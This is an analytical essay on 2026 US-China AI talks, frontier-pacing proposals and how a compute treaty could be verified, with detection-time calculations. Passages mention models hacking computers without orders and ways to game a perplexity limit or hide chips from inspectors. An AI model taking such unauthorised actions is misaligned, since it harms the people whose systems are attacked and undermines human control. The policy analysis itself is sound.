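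That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. It is narrow, and outsiders can't check it. But both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, unlike most of what American officials announced after the November 2026 summit.

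The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office, though unofficial talks continued. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant described the dialogue's setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no such standard exists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling Semafor that the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".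 Both countries have an interest in this, since a criminal with a good hacking model can attack banks in either one. It would require more of China, because most Chinese laboratories publish weights that any criminal can download.

Bessent did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

### The Washington summit

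A few days before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported, though it was only the first under Trump. Because Bessent and He also run the trade talks, they can offer concessions on one subject for gains on another, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end the talks on safety.

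Trump opposed new rules for AI, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology sector to slow down.

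Each government then published its own list of results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange "by November", and agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls these an "AI Dialogue", due to meet "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua adds that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

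The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list contains no such agreement. Beijing's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the American choice (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). The difference is probably harmless, because the administration uses its new name for all AI. A treaty would need better definitions, though. Before the talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as "frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*), but neither list defines any such term.

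### What the incident channel could do

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might cause a nuclear detonation, and to announce in advance certain missile launches in the other's direction. An AI equivalent might cover the theft of a model's weights, or a model that attacks foreign computers without orders.

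If OpenAI's models had hacked Alibaba instead of Hugging Face in July, officials would have needed to tell Beijing which computers the models had reached and how to shut the models out for a message to be useful. Sending that information would also have meant admitting an American company's fault and showing Chinese intelligence what the models could do. Officials would have been tempted to wait until they were certain, which could have taken days.

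Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a state that had ordered the attack could blame a runaway model. Practice would help with that decision, and a Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* recommends joint exercises. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as these exercises.

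Calls between governments also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. The meeting lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

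The leaders did agree to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It covers nuclear war, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. Neither *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) nor *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) mentions AI among the declaration's subjects. According to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026), the trip produced little else.

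What the public knows about AI at Shenzhen comes from each side's separate account. The September agreements are in the table for comparison:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" | Written by both |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Written by both |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump: "minimum guardrails" would be good | Not mentioned | Spoken, American only |
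| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: humans must be involved | Not mentioned | Spoken, American only |
| Safety risks and human control (November) | Bessent, beforehand: human judgment should stay in command | Xi: coordinate on risks and keep AI under human control | Written in the Chinese account |

Trump mentioned the guardrails in an NBC interview and said the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Neither government is committed to anything, because the guardrails have no definition, no text and no confirmation from China.

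Bessent's claim is more substantive. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, neither side may launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second is far weaker, because a general could approve an offensive and then let drones choose every target in it. Even the first needs a definition of "involved", since the word would otherwise cover a soldier who clicks "approve" 50 times a minute.

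Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains only one sentence on AI, which is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't mention armed forces.

Neither government has published a penalty for breaking these understandings, or a way to find out whether the other has broken them. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still valued the September agreements because working groups can keep disputes from escalating. This is a fair defence of a hotline, because both countries want it to work. A limit on weapons or on the speed of research would need more than working groups, because each side could gain by cheating. The leaders are due to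 meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for it in essays under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", and ThePrint reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for it too. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei described a gradual route to international cooperation. According to Roytburg, he wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

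OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit in steps. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

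Such a limit needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. It also falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and compute, so a laboratory can estimate the result of a training run before starting it. This is a real advantage, because a limit ought to stop a dangerous run before it produces the model.

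Human ability is a poor reference point on the perplexity scale, however. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small models did. Negotiators would have to guess which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. His most damaging objection was that using it as a measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

 

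Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached its limit would have a strong reason to use its chips for reinforcement learning, and its models could become more dangerous without any change in the official measure.

Gaming a perplexity measure could also be simple. A developer can rescale a model's scores to spread its probabilities more widely, which raises the perplexity but leaves the most likely token unchanged at every step. Inspectors who had the weights could undo the rescaling. Anyone can get the weights of an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give inspectors access to theirs.

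Congress could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Antitrust authorities could treat the OpenAI proposal as collusion because it involves an agreement among competitors to hold back products, a problem that a law might solve. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 21 points in that time, about three times a typical American lead.

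### Can America slow down alone?

The argument that Rhodium Group draws from Anthropic's views, that America can slow down only if someone also slows China, runs roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming dangerous faster than developers are learning to control it, and a slower pace would give them time.
2. It would be at least as bad for China to build the most powerful AI first.
3. China is only months behind, so it would overtake an America that slowed down for long.
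4. China will not slow down merely because America does.
5. The United States can slow China, either with controls or through an agreement that it can verify.
6. Therefore America should slow down, but only together with measures that slow China.

A slowdown reduces the danger only if developers use the extra time to work on safety. Factories would also keep making chips during the slowdown, so the first large training run afterwards could bring a bigger jump in capabilities than usual.

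How soon China would catch up depends on the size of the American lead and each country's speed. If the United States is six months ahead and drops to half speed while China continues at full speed, China gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. Export controls that cut China's speed by a quarter would extend this to two years, and controls that cut it by half would prevent China from catching up at all.

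This calculation assumes that the pace of China's AI progress doesn't depend on America's. Yet Anthropic attributes a significant part of Chinese progress to distillation. A lab that trains its models on Claude's answers would have less to learn if Claude stopped improving, so it might catch up but would struggle to get ahead. To the extent that Anthropic is right about distillation, slowing down alone is less risky for the United States.

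Nobody has tested whether China would follow an American pause. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether America sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. A government with that concern might welcome American restraint, though it might also use the time to catch up. A one-month pause would test this with fairly little loss, since it would shorten the American lead, now between three and eight months, by at most one month.

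### Objections to pacing

Export controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and Washington tightened them in November instead. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see a joint limit on the pace of AI development as a request to stay in second place. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip controls among the questions the two sides still have to settle.

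Bessent's remark about China's position suggests the opposite, that the American lead makes talks possible. Both views can be right, because pressure may bring a rival into talks, but the rival will sign only if compliance eases that pressure. Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections, for example by licensing H200s for declared data centres with verified locations, but China would keep the chips if the agreement then collapsed.

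Another objection is that pacing protects the companies that propose it. Roytburg points out that rich developers can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was the bigger risk, a view that suits his business.

This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Requiring expensive tests of every developer would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. A cap on capability would do the reverse, since the leaders would have to wait while everyone else caught up.

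MIRI considers pacing too weak and wants a halt. In 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, took more than three times the permitted number of operations. The treaty would therefore outlaw the main work of every frontier laboratory, and the researchers accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The treaty's advantage is that inspectors would not have to judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

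### How inspectors could verify a limit

Verification would start with counting chips. Few factories can make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could compare the factories' production records with lists of chips in declared data centres. Chips already smuggled would be missing from those lists. Each government would also have to open its supply chain to the other, which Huawei and Nvidia would both dislike.

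Inspectors would then look for undeclared sites. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 160 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. Satellites can detect the heat and the cooling equipment, and grid records show where the electricity goes. But a site with 20,000 chips needs only about 32 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory.

At declared sites, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the list. If 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. The chips should prove their identity with secret keys, because smugglers have copied serial numbers.

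The last step is to find out what the chips have been doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a log of its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could rerun short stretches of training and check whether the results matched the log and the chips' records. To protect trade secrets, they could do this on secure computers inside the developer's building.

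Reinforcement learning would be harder to check. Much of it consists of a model attempting problems, which looks a lot like serving customers and doesn't require all the chips to be in one place.

#### How long would a secret training run take?

Suppose a treaty forbids a training run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The time it takes on hidden chips is

$$T = \frac{C}{h \times N \times r \times u}$$

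where C is the number of operations, N is the country's stock of chips, h is the hidden share, r is each chip's speed and u is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and that America has about 14 million. The last column assumes that inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month:

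| Hidden H100s | Share of China's stock | Share of America's stock | Length of run | Chance of discovery before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 4 years | 99% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.7% | 293 days | 64% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 1.4% | 146 days | 40% |
| 660,000 | 33% | 4.7% | 44 days | 14% |

Inspectors can therefore miss small sites without much harm, because a small site takes years to finish. The figures in the last column are probably too low for the largest projects, which are easier to see. The 660,000 chips in the bottom row, equal to Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025, would need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A cheat could spread them over many sites, but this would slow the work.

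A 5% error in counting chips would be tolerable for China's stock but not for America's, where the missed chips could finish the training run in about six weeks. A treaty should therefore limit the number of unaccounted-for chips, not their share of the total. The limit would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. If a new method made training 2.5 times as efficient, the gain Moonshot claims for Kimi K3, the 293-day run would take 117 days.

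No court could punish a country caught cheating, but the other country could respond by resuming its own training. If China caught America cheating, it could complete the same training run in about two months with a quarter of its chips. If America caught China, it would need about three weeks with a tenth of its chips. This threat is credible and takes few resources to carry out as long as both countries keep their chips and staff ready. It would fail if the cheating country's new model could improve itself so quickly that a head start of a few weeks was decisive.
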